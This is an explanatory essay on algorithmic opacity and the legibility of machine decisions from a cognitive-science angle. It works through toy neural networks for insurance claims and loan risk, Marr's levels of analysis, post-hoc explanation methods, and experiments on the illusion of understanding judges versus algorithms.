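# Algorithmic opacity and the legibility of machine decisions: accounts from cognitive science

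## What makes a machine decision opaque

Algorithmic opacity means that a person lacks the knowledge to explain what a computer system did. Such systems rank posts in news feeds, advise judges on sentencing and estimate whether borrowers will repay. Many are black boxes, meaning that a person can see the inputs and outputs but either cannot see the workings in between or cannot make sense of them. Its opposite, legibility, is how easily a person can follow a decision or the reasons given for it. Cognitive scientists, who study how minds take in and use information, treat opacity and legibility as facts about a particular person facing a particular system, so experiments can measure them.

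### A network with every number on show

Suppose a car insurer wants software that picks out claims for an investigator. The software receives information on whether each claim came with a police report and whether it came with photographs. An experienced employee knows that the suspicious claims are the ones with exactly one of the two, so a programmer writes a rule that refers those claims. Anyone who can read the rule can explain why a claim was referred.

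Now suppose the insurer trains a neural network instead. A neural network is a mathematical function built from simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers (the weights), adds up the results and passes a signal on. Let *r* be 1 if there is a report and 0 if not, and let *p* do the same for photographs. After training, the network might look like this:

$$a = \max(0,\ r+p), \qquad b = \max(0,\ r+p-1), \qquad \text{score} = a - 2b$$

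The software refers any claim that scores above one half. With no documents, the score is 0. With one document, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the score is 1. With both documents, *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, so the score is again 0. The network gives the same results as the programmer's rule, but the condition "exactly one" isn't written anywhere in it.

Nobody chose those numbers. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the usual procedure. Developers fix the layout of the network and give the weights starting values. A learning algorithm then runs past cases through the network, measures how far the outputs fall from the right answers, and adjusts the weights to shrink that gap, over and over. Finally the developers try the result on cases they kept out of the training. Different starting values can lead somewhere else entirely. This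 second network refers the same claims as the one above:

$$c = \max(0,\ r-p), \qquad d = \max(0,\ p-r), \qquad \text{score} = c + d$$

Here *c* detects a report without photographs and *d* detects photographs without a report, whereas *a* in the earlier network counts documents. A person needs descriptions like these to explain either network, and the weights do not include them. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) makes the same point about large networks, which often respond to abstract properties that do not correspond neatly to individual weights. Knowing those properties may explain far more than knowing the weights.

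A patient reader can still understand a system with so few numbers, but not a large network. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) reports that some networks have hundreds of billions of connections. Reading a hundred billion weights at one per second, without sleep, would take more than three thousand years, and it would not be enough to understand the network. *Artificial cognition* (Taylor and Taylor, 2020) quotes two researchers, Lillicrap and Kording, who grant that science can have a complete description of a trained network, yet know of nobody who feels they "grasp how processing in these networks truly works".

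Stein and Raidl add a distinction between not knowing what patterns in the world the finished network has picked up and not knowing how training produced the network. The second can baffle even designers who have full access to the learning process.

### Opaque to whom

The standard definition of opacity comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009), which discusses scientific simulations and predates today's networks. Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque, relative to a person X at a time t, if "X does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements". So the insurer's network can be opaque to a claims handler but not to an engineer, and it can stop being opaque to the handler once the engineer explains it. Humphreys calls a process *essentially* opaque if X, given X's nature, could never know all of these elements. Zednik interprets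 "never" as a practical limit that depends on X's time, money and computing power, so better tools can reduce the number of processes that are essentially opaque.

The weak point of this definition is the phrase "epistemically relevant elements". Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, presents a dilemma. If a computation is divided into a few large steps, a scientist can know something about all of them, so the process isn't opaque. If it is divided into millions of single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Zednik counts an element as relevant to a person who can cite it to explain the output, so engineers, regulators and customers need different elements. He sorts their questions using David Marr's levels of analysis, a scheme from cognitive science. Beisbart distrusts answers of this sort, because a process would then stop being opaque to anyone who didn't care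 how it worked. He prefers to call a method opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

His objection succeeds against tying opacity to a person's curiosity, but it has less force when the person has a job to do. A claims handler who must justify to a customer why a claim was referred needs certain facts whether or not they interest her.

Why does she lack them? In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell named three sources of opacity, and each calls for its own remedy.

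- **Secrecy.** The owner keeps the code as a trade secret. Fleisher's examples include Facebook's news feed and COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used in sentencing. The remedy is disclosure, to the public or at least to an auditor.
- **Lack of technical skill.** The code is open, but the person cannot read it. Here the remedy is training, or an account in ordinary language from somebody who can.
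- **A mismatch between machine-scale calculation and human reasoning.** The developers have the code and the skill and still cannot say why the system does what it does. Someone then has to build a simpler system, or find a way to translate the complicated one.

Laws can easily address the wrong source of opacity. A French law of 2016 provides, in some circumstances, for telling citizens the parameters and weights behind a decision about them. Taylor and Taylor think such a disclosure would be meaningless to any user, and the small network above suggests why, since disclosure removes the secrecy but not the mismatch. An outside expert could still use the weights, for example to run the system on test cases. Humphreys later gave the opacity of deep networks a separate label, "representational opacity". As *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains,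 part of his point is that the features a network constructs may have no clear meaning for scientists in the relevant field.

### What a person can hold in mind

Two ideas from psychology help explain the mismatch. One is the mental model, a person's inner picture of how something behaves, which they use to predict it. The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in the 1940s that people carry "small-scale models" of reality, which they use to anticipate events and decide what to do. *Reasoning about possibilities* recounts his favourite example, Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of gears and shafts that forecast the tides but looked nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea. Similarly, a mental model of a computer system can predict its outputs well and still be quite wrong about how it works inside.

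The other idea is the chunk, which is several pieces of information that a person holds in mind as one unit. Gilchrist (2015), in *How should we measure chunks?*, gives the example of AWOLNASAMIA, a string of eleven letters that becomes three items for someone who knows the acronyms AWOL, NASA and MIA. Chunks matter because working memory, the store that keeps information active while a person uses it, is small. George Miller estimated its capacity at about seven chunks. Nelson Cowan later lowered the estimate to about four, and Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, also estimated three or four. Without rehearsal, the contents last about 15 to 20 seconds, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*.

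The insurer's first network already contains more than four numbers, counting the 1s that are left unwritten. The phrase "exactly one document" describes the same behaviour as a single chunk, or unit in memory, so a person can think with the phrase but not with the full set of numbers. Since chunks depend on what someone already knows, the same printout can be manageable for a specialist and unmanageable for a newcomer. Applying the memory limit to models is an inference, because the experiments use colours, shapes and words. A person with pencil and paper can also work through far more than four items, so the limit only restricts how much of a model anyone can survey at once.

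### Simpler models and explanations after the fact

Designers have two broad ways to deal with the mismatch. They can use an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree or a weighted sum. Or they can keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the decision that a separate method produces afterwards.

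The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for interpretable models because for many uses they are about as accurate as black boxes. Where that holds, there seems to be little reason to use a black box. But Fleisher notes that many developers see a large accuracy advantage for deep networks in tasks such as image recognition and translation, and post-hoc methods exist for those cases. A model with a simple form can also be opaque, because working memory is limited. People can't follow a decision tree with a thousand branches, even though it is called interpretable.

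A widely used post-hoc method called LIME shows how the other approach works. It varies the input around one case, records what the black box does each time, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Take a claim with a report and no photographs, which scores 1. Remove the report and the score falls to 0; add photographs and it also falls to 0. The weighted sum that fits is

$$\text{score} \approx r - p$$

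and the explanation would read: the report counted towards referral, and photographs would have counted against it. For this claim that is right. For a claim with photographs and no report, the formula gives −1 and the network gives 1.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation accurately describes what produced the decision. Comparing outputs, as above, is a weak way to check it. The two networks at the start agree on every possible claim but compute their answers differently, so a stand-in could match a black box's outputs perfectly and still misdescribe how it works. Fleisher calls this concern the rationalization objection. It holds that post-hoc methods offer rationalizations rather than explanations, because they compute something different from the original system and sometimes disagree with it. He replies that science is full of idealized models that misrepresent their subject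 and still teach people a great deal about it.

That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether a particular explanation helps. An idealization helps when it omits what doesn't matter, and *r* − *p* omits half the rule. Users may not notice the omission. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that simplified explanations of single cases lead people to overestimate what they know, a version of the illusion of explanatory depth (believing one understands how something works until one tries to explain it in detail). Finding out whether an explanation helped requires testing the people who read it.

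### Three measures of understanding

The easiest test of understanding is to show people an explanation and have them rate a statement such as "I understand how the AI works". This measures *rated understanding*. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, observe that most evaluations stop at subjective measures such as this or use models too accurate to need correcting. A harder test is *simulation*, in which the person predicts what the model will output for a given input and the researcher counts the correct predictions. The third measure is *error detection*, which tests whether the person can tell when or where the machine is wrong.

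Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, compared ratings with simulation. They showed 200 people jagged curves, each with a coloured heatmap marking the stretch that had supposedly counted most in an AI's decision to label the curve A or B. The true rule was that a peak in the decisive stretch meant A and a valley meant B. The researchers shifted the heatmap so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the decisive stretch, depending on the group. After 20 practice curves with feedback, each person predicted the AI's label for 20 more.

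| Overlap with the right stretch | Mean simulation accuracy (chance = 50%) | Agreed that they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 59% |
| 70% | 54% | 40% |
| 55% | 53% | 37% |

People in the bottom row predicted labels at close to chance, yet more than a third of them still said they understood. Simulation is also an imperfect test of understanding. With the fully correct overlay, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels correctly, but only 12 of those people could state the rule. Nine described a wrong rule and two described none. Some of them may have had a mental model like Kelvin's tide predictor, though Baer and colleagues caution that a pattern in a curve is hard to put into words.

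Their simulated AI never made a mistake, so the experiment could not test error detection. Kruschel and colleagues tested it by having 42 people forecast bicycle rentals with the help of an interpretable model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. Participants correctly answered about 48% of multiple-choice questions about how the model behaved, compared with 20% expected from guessing. They correctly answered about 33% of questions about where it went badly wrong, compared with 17% from guessing. The questions differed and the sample was small, so the gap between the two scores is only suggestive. Participants' own forecasts were still more accurate than the model's, with an average error of 99 rentals compared with 121. Knowledge of bicycles and weather probably helped, which is why the researchers measured knowledge of the model separately.

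The insurer's network shows how much the three scores can differ. A hypothetical claims handler, Marta, has a screen that displays whichever fact raised a claim's score. The claims in her first week all happen to lack photographs, and only some include a police report. Each referral carries the line "Main reason: police report". Marta concludes that reports trigger referrals, finds that this fits everything she has seen, and rates her understanding at six out of seven.

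Her employer then gives her eight new claims, two of each possible kind, and asks what the network will do. She is right about the claims with only a report and the claims with nothing. She is wrong about the claims with both documents, which the network clears, and the claims with only photographs, which it refers. She gets four out of eight, the score expected from guessing. Next she reviews twenty referrals, five of which are mistakes. Those five involve honest drivers who had no photographs because a tow truck had taken the car away, and the towing receipt is in each file. Every referral carries the familiar line about the police report, and she approves all five mistaken ones.

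A colleague who had worked out the real rule would get all eight predictions right. He could still miss the same five mistakes, because the network never receives the towing receipt, and he would need to know about car accidents to think of looking for one.

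## A loan-risk model: whose questions an explanation must answer

Marta needed to know when the insurer's network would be wrong. An engineer repairing that network, or a driver whose claim it had referred, would have different questions. Zednik uses the example of a bank's loan-risk model to sort such questions. A learning algorithm finds correlations between earlier borrowers' details, such as income, age and home address, and whether they repaid on time. The finished model takes a new applicant's details and returns a score for the risk of lending to that person.

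### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, proposed in 1982 that a full account of any information-processing system has three levels. The *computational* level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute in its surroundings. The *algorithmic* level covers the steps it takes and the form in which it holds information. The *implementational* level covers where in the physical machinery those steps happen.

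One of Marr's own examples was a cash register, which adds prices. As Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recount in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, addition suits the job because shoppers expect the same total whatever order the items go through in. The register might add digit by digit, carrying the tens. Its hardware might be gears or a chip, and the same method can run on either.

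Zednik writes *f* for the rule that takes the model's inputs to its outputs, and *f′* for the regularity in the world between the things those inputs and outputs stand for, which here are people's circumstances and their repayments. Stating *f* answers a what-question, but answering a why-question requires showing that *f* tracks *f′*.

### Five people and one score

Zednik then asks what each person who deals with the model must know to do their part. He takes the roles from a 2018 scheme by Tomsett and colleagues.

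The clerk enters an applicant's data and passes on the result, and therefore asks *what*-questions about which inputs to enter, in which format, and which output matters. The bank officer decides on the loan and has to know what the model's output means for the bank. The applicant wants to know which of his circumstances counted. The auditor must find out whether the model associates, for example, a foreign place of birth with high risk. Zednik assigns *why*-questions to all three. The developer has to repair or improve the model and therefore asks *how* it works, and sometimes *where*. Tomsett's scheme also includes the earlier borrowers whose records were used to train the model. They too mostly ask *why*-questions, to learn which facts about them the model uses.

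Zednik's officer sees an output of 0.794, but the paper has no applicant to go with it. Suppose he is Pavel, born on 5 April 1998, who earns 21,000 euros a year and lives in the Harbour district. Let *L* be 1 if an applicant earns under 25,000, *Y* be 1 if the applicant is under 30, and *D* be 1 if the address is in Harbour. Otherwise each is 0. An invented model small enough to print might be:

$$h = \max(0,\ L+Y-1), \qquad z = 1.8h + 0.8D - 1.25, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

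The inner unit *h* is 1 for young people on low pay and 0 for everyone else. The last formula converts *z* into a risk between 0 and 1. For Pavel, *h* and *D* are both 1, so *z* is 1.35 and the risk is 0.794. The bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.7.

| Person | Question | Answer in Pavel's case |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | What? | Enter the birth date as 19980405. Pass on the value of RISK, which is 0.794. |
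| Bank officer | Why? | The score means high risk. Among past borrowers, young people on low pay often missed payments, and so did people in Harbour. |
| Applicant | Why? | Three things counted against you: your income, your age and your address. |
| Auditor | Why? | The address tips the decision. The same man living elsewhere scores 0.634 and gets the loan. The bank must show that "Harbour" is not a stand-in for place of birth. |
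| Developer | How and where? | One unit detects low pay combined with youth and adds 1.8. The address adds 0.8. The program runs on a rented server in Ireland. |

Mistakes in the clerk's answer matter, even though it looks trivial. If the clerk typed 05041998 and the software took the first four digits as the year, it would calculate Pavel's age as more than 1,500 years. Then *h* would be 0, the risk would fall to 0.389, and he would get the loan.

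If we swapped the answers, Pavel could do little with the number 1.8, and the developer couldn't fix a fault knowing only that Pavel's age counted against him.

### Looking out instead of in

Zednik argues that answering why-questions about a model means "looking out" at the environment in which it learned or in which people now use it. He therefore rejects, for these questions, the black-box metaphor's suggestion that the solution is to open the box.

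The Harbour district illustrates his point. A developer can see that the address adds 0.8, but the formula doesn't explain why lending there should be risky. The reason may be that a shipyard closed and many borrowers lost their jobs, which can be learned from the town's history and the bank's records. If the yard has since reopened, the officer has a good reason to overrule the model, but inspecting the software would not have revealed it.

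Zednik's own test case is an old story, which he calls "probably apocryphal", about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. It sorted the photographs well by detecting the weather, because all the photographs of friendly tanks were taken in sunshine and all those of enemy tanks under cloud.

The story supports him up to a point. Someone could study the weights for a long time without finding the problem, while a look through the photographs might reveal it in a minute. But the two sets of photographs might also have differed in season, camera or background, and the photographs alone can't show which difference the network picked up. To find out, somebody has to test the network on new pictures, such as an enemy tank in sunshine and a friendly tank under cloud. It will get both right if it tracks tanks and both wrong if it tracks weather. A heatmap might also settle the matter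 by highlighting the sky.

Zednik's definition already requires this extra step, since a why-answer has to match the model's rule *f* to a regularity in the world. We can find candidate reasons by studying the environment, then choose among them by experimenting on the model, without examining its internals. The auditor used the same method when she changed Pavel's address and watched the score. The tank story is probably not true, so it can illustrate the mistake but isn't evidence of how often networks make it.

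Answering how-questions does require looking inside the model. Zednik thinks a real risk model would probably develop its own categories rather than simply add up income and age. One category might resemble "foolhardy" and include a person who once lost money in a Ponzi scheme. A developer has to find those categories to change the model in a controlled way.

One of his examples comes from a 2018 study by Hupkes and colleagues, who trained networks to work out sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), reading from left to right. There are two sensible methods:

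- **Finish each bracket first.** 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1.
- **Keep a running total and flip signs where the brackets demand it.** 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1.

Both methods give the same final answer, so it can't show which one a network uses, but their intermediate values differ. Just after reading the 3, a network that finishes brackets should hold −1, and one that keeps a running total should hold 6. Hupkes and colleagues trained a second network to read the intermediate value from the first one's internal activity, and the readings fitted the running total better. However, Zednik points out that reading a value this way doesn't give a developer the means to change it.

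Where-questions mostly concern hardware engineers, but they sometimes matter to other people. Pavel may want to know which country the bank keeps his data in, because privacy rules differ. After a fatal crash, investigators may need to find the part of a self-driving car that recorded the moments before impact.

### Exact detail and bare meaning

Even when we know which question a person is asking, we still have to decide how to word the answer. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as report IR 8367, applies fuzzy-trace theory to this problem. The theory is a psychological account of memory and decision associated with Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd.

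According to the theory, people store information in several forms at once. The *verbatim* form is the exact detail, such as a score of 0.794, and the *gist* is the basic meaning, such as "this loan is risky". People can recall both, but they prefer to decide using the least precise form that still distinguishes their options. If an officer is comparing applicants who score 0.794 and 0.12, "risky" and "safe" are enough. If the scores are 0.794 and 0.91, both applicants are risky, so the officer needs a slightly finer gist, "riskier". People use the exact figures only when that gist also fails to distinguish the options.

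Here is the refusal in verbatim style:

> The model added 1.8 because you earn under 25,000 euros and are under 30, and 0.8 because you live in Harbour. It then subtracted 1.25, which left a total of 1.35. That converts to a risk of 0.794, which is above our limit of 0.7.

And here is a gist:

> We think there is a real chance you could not keep up the payments. Your pay leaves little to spare, you have had few years to build up savings, and many borrowers in your area have fallen behind. A loan you cannot repay would hurt you as well as us.

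Broniatowski calls the detailed kind an explanation and the meaningful kind an interpretation. (This sense of "interpretation" has little to do with an interpretable *model*.) An explanation describes the mechanism and mainly serves developers. An interpretation connects the output to people's goals and what they already know. In his example of a car's warning light, the explanation is that the car's computer detected an irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should see a mechanic.

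In fuzzy-trace theory, people use background knowledge to form a gist alongside the verbatim detail, not from it. Broniatowski imagines a program that answers a yes-or-no question correctly only 26.7% of the time. A novice sees a bad score, but a computer scientist sees a useful program, because reversing every answer would make it right 73.3% of the time. The expert's gist is simpler than the table of results but shows more insight. On the same test, the gist of a 52.4% score is "no better than a coin toss".

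So sending Pavel the arithmetic doesn't ensure that he gets the point. People who are good with numbers, or who enjoy mental effort, make more use of exact detail than others do. Zednik sorts people by role alone, so Broniatowski's account fills a gap, since two bank officers with the same job may need different wording.

A gist can leave out a fact the person needs. The friendly version above mentions Pavel's area but not that he would have got the loan if he had lived at another address. If he is deciding whether to complain, the omitted fact is the most important one in the case. Broniatowski's rule of giving no more detail than a person needs for a consequential decision only works if the writer knows which decision the person faces.

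Much of the evidence for the theory comes from people weighing medical and other risks, not reading software output. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) reports a partial test. In two experiments with 54 people each, participants uncovered facts about two options one at a time, took notes, and chose an option when they felt ready. An AI assistant summarised their notes either as a gist or in verbatim detail, and a comparison condition had no assistant. People chose more accurately with the assistant, especially when useful facts turned up unpredictably. Verbatim summaries led to longer searching, while gist summaries went with more efficient use of the facts. These results fit the theory, but the participants were reading summaries of their own notes, not trying to understand a model's decision.

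### Is opacity the real trouble?

Zednik and Broniatowski both assume that opacity is worth fixing. Brożek, Furman and colleagues (2023) doubt this in *The black box problem revisited*, published in *Artificial Intelligence and Law*. They argue that the term "black box" covers four separate worries.

Brożek and colleagues discuss *opacity* using an imagined program that recommends sentences for repeat offenders. Its designers know that it searches a huge database for patterns, even if they can't say which pattern led to a given sentence. Nobody knows even that much about how a judge decides, because people reach decisions mostly without awareness and psychologists are still trying to discover how. The human mind, they argue, is therefore "much more of a black box".

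*Strangeness* explains why people accept judges anyway. People automatically interpret each other in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, so other people's decisions seem transparent. Software doesn't fit that scheme, and Brożek and colleagues expect the discomfort this causes to last.

A system is *unpredictable* when it surprises people in unwelcome ways. If a very complicated network added pairs of numbers from 1 to 100 and had never made a mistake, nobody would demand to know how it worked. But people build learning systems to find what they would not have found themselves, so some of the results will be surprising.

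*Justification* is the demand for good reasons. On this account, judges often decide first and find their reasons later. A machine could do the same. One part would find patterns in past cases, and another would look for acceptable legal grounds for the result. If the second part found none, it would send the decision back.

Brożek and colleagues conclude that the serious problems are strangeness and unpredictability, not opacity and justification. They don't want the law to require more explanation for decisions made by software than for those made by people, at least where the software performs no worse.

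Pavel's case suggests the best reply. Suppose the bank adopts Brożek and colleagues' two-part design. The pattern-finder refuses him, and the other part searches for an acceptable reason and finds that his income is low. This is true, and any loan officer would accept it. But a man of the same age and income across the river gets his loan, because the address made the difference. The auditor can't learn this from the justification. She needs to know which pattern the model used, and Brożek and colleagues admit that this knowledge is missing.

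Knowing in general how the system learns doesn't tell us how it makes decisions. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) make this point about much larger systems in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Engineers understand the hardware, the software and the training goal, but they can't work out from these what procedure the finished network uses to decide.

The comparison with judges is fair, but the opacity of judges doesn't make software clear. The comparison also gives a reason not to lower the standard for machines. An auditor can run a model on a thousand slightly different versions of Pavel in an afternoon, which would be impractical with a loan officer. It seems reasonable to ask for answers that are so easy to get.

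Brożek and colleagues give up part of the claim in their conclusion. They write that a sophisticated algorithm may be fully understandable only to specialists, so users and affected people should get a simplified description, or the algorithm will remain a black box for some of them. This is close to Zednik's view that opacity is relative to a person. The distinctions Brożek and colleagues draw are still useful, because an explanation can remove a person's ignorance without reducing the strangeness.

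### Levels of analysis for language models

Researchers have revived Marr's scheme for language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Ku and colleagues match each of the scheme's three levels with methods used to study minds.

At the computational level, they start from the training goal. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where that ought not to matter. When GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, was asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if it was 29, probably because people write "30" more often. This is an example of what Zednik calls looking out, since it explains the model's behavior by the text it learned from.

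At the algorithmic level, researchers infer hidden structure from behaviour, as psychologists do. When they asked GPT-4 directly whether women are poor managers, it gave a cautious answer that warned against stereotypes. When they asked it to pair words with the names Julia and Ben, it often matched Julia with "home" and "wedding" and Ben with "management" and "salary".

They place artificial neurons and circuits at the implementational level. A circuit is a group of connected parts that together carry out a function. Researchers can replace the activity at one point in a network and see whether the output changes.

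Other writers divide the levels differently. Keller and Eisenmann leave neurons at the implementational level but move circuits to the algorithmic one. Their example is Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers traced the model's internal activity and found two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. These steps are a procedure, but the researchers found them by following parts of the network, so the finding could belong to either level. Zednik used "where" to mean physical hardware. Artificial neurons exist only as numbers in a program, so in his scheme they would help to answer "how". Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks blur the boundary between the two levels.

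Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, treat the algorithmic level as one that two kinds of research can inform. Experiments with prompts, the text people give a model, reveal what it can do. Work on weights and internal activity reveals how the network realises particular functions. Both can help explain the steps in between. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sorts evidence rather than explanations into three levels: what a model does, what information its internal states hold, and whether it uses that information. These levels are "similar but not identical" to Marr's.

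The boundary between the computational and algorithmic levels is also blurry. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that learned to add as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Earlier researchers had found different circuits in different networks and disagreed about whether the networks shared a method. The networks did share one at a more abstract level. The paper describes this shared solution as computational in Marr's sense, and also as an algorithm in its title.

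Even at the computational level, researchers do not agree on what problem a model is solving. Ku and colleagues take it to be predicting the next token. Keller and Eisenmann argue that such a simple goal does not rule out sophisticated processing inside the model, contrary to what some critics infer. They note that evolution's goals are simple too, and animals still came to defend territories and form social bonds. Success at a task also does not reveal the method. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a model may solve the same problem as people by a different method, much as the two ways of handling brackets both gave −1.

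How-answers for language models are still incomplete. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), researchers can identify a pathway that contributes to an output without knowing what the other pathways do. Most methods for finding circuits also explain only a single token. As with the insurer's small network, being able to see every number doesn't help much. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that a complete record of the calculation amounts to a formal proof that a given input produces a given output, but doesn't count it as a good explanation.

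If Pavel's bank replaced its risk model with a language model, the clerk's question would be as easy to answer as before. The developer's would be much harder, because a letter of refusal runs to hundreds of tokens. The officer would have trouble too, because the model would have learned mostly from text written outside the bank, and the regularity behind its verdict on Harbour might not be in the bank's records.

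## Judges, doctors and algorithms: the feeling of understanding

Brożek and colleagues argued that people accept judges because human decisions seem transparent, even though nobody knows how a judge's mind reaches them. If that is right, people should lose some of their confidence when they try to explain how a judge decides. Psychologists have tested this prediction with a method first used on everyday objects such as zippers and can openers.

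### Rating, explaining and rating again

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the method in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes its steps. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They used it to rate how well they understood how 48 things work, then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. After that, they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

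People rated their understanding of how devices work lower after they had tried to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it was stronger for mechanisms than for facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how its parts work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker, and wants instructions, not a lesson on radio waves. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, describe other suggested causes. People who can name the main parts of a system often assume they understand the whole, and most people rarely practise explaining complicated things.

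A fall in people's ratings of their own understanding can reflect more than the gaps they have just discovered. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* reports that people rated their understanding of speedometers lower after explaining helicopters or zippers. Trying to explain one difficult thing seems to make people more modest about how well they understand others. Comparing the falls for two things is therefore more informative than looking at one alone.

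### Why a judge seems clearer than an algorithm

Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) made that comparison between people and software in *The Human Black-Box*, using three experiments with about 400 online participants each. Each participant read about one decision-maker, either a person or an algorithm. In the first experiment, a judge on a parole board or the COMPAS software estimated the risk that a prisoner would reoffend. In the second, a recruiter or an algorithm reviewed recorded job interviews. In the third, a radiologist or an algorithm looked for osteoarthritis in MRI scans.

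Half of the participants rated their understanding immediately, from 1 ("do not understand at all") to 7 ("completely understand"). The other half rated theirs after explaining the decision process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they didn't know a step. The two columns of ratings below therefore come from different people.

| Decision-maker | Rated straight away | Rated after trying to explain | Difference |
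|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Parole algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Recruiting algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Scan-reading algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

People who rated straight away put the judge 1.39 points above the algorithm, but the gap was only 0.19 among people who had tried to explain. Ratings dropped more for humans than for algorithms, a difference that was statistically reliable in all three experiments but fairly small (a partial eta squared of 0.02 or 0.03, meaning it accounted for 2 or 3% of the variation in ratings not explained by other factors).

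Nobody tested what the participants knew about judges or algorithms. The experiments show that people claimed more understanding before trying to explain the decisions than after, especially when a human made them. Those who had tried to explain still rated their understanding of the recruiter 0.80 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm. Some of that difference may be justified, since many of them have probably been through a job interview.

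Bonezzi and colleagues think one of the causes is *projection*, working out what is in someone else's mind by consulting one's own. Earlier research had found that people project more onto those who seem similar to them. Someone who reads about a judge may imagine herself assessing the prisoner, find she has a fair idea of how to do it, and conclude that she understands the judge. She is less likely to project onto software in this way.

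They first tested this by changing how well people thought they could do the judge's job. They told some of the 400 participants that predicting reoffending is rather easy and that ordinary people are good at it, and told the others that it is very difficult and that ordinary people are bad at it. Everyone then rated a judge or an algorithm, tried to explain its decisions, and rated it again.

| What participants read | Rating of judge, before and after | Rating of algorithm, before and after |
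|---|---|---|
| The task is easy | 4.64, then 3.26 | 3.96, then 3.23 |
| The task is difficult | 3.76, then 3.29 | 3.99, then 3.08 |

Among people who read that the task was easy, ratings of how well they understood the judge fell further after they tried to explain than ratings for the algorithm did. The gap was 0.38 standard deviations, a unit based on the usual spread between people. Among those who read that the task was difficult, there was no reliable difference. The information changed the size of this drop, the illusion of understanding, by 0.52 standard deviations for the judge and by only 0.11 for the algorithm, which could easily be chance. Final ratings in all four groups were between 3.08 and 3.29, so the information mostly affected how confident people were before they tried to explain.

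People's ratings of how well they understood their own way of assessing a prisoner also correlated more strongly with their ratings of the judge (0.76) than of the algorithm (0.48). A general habit of giving high or low ratings can't easily explain the difference, because it would affect both correlations.

In the other test, which used the radiologist again, Bonezzi and colleagues asked some participants to write down how they differed from a radiologist, or from an algorithm, before they rated anything. Without this exercise, the ratings fell by 1.06 for the radiologist and 0.51 for the algorithm, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. With it, they fell by 0.36 and 0.65, and the difference was not reliable. The exercise reduced the illusion about the radiologist by 0.53 standard deviations and again barely affected the one about the algorithm.

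This result fits projection but is weaker evidence for it. A person who lists her differences from a radiologist will probably think of medical school, which is a good reason to claim less understanding of radiology even if she was never projecting. The experiment with the easy and difficult tasks doesn't have this problem.

In a further experiment on recruiting, illusory understanding led people to trust human decisions more. Bonezzi and colleagues note that projection could also reduce trust. Someone who knows he would favour applicants of his own sex may expect a recruiter to do the same, and so prefer the algorithm.

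### A diagram that made people more willing

The feeling of understanding also affects whether patients will use medical software. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,699 people. Participants reported how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm identifies skin cancer, and how likely they would be to use a service that relied on one or the other. They overestimated how well they understood the doctor's method. They also felt they understood the algorithm less, which made them more reluctant to use it.

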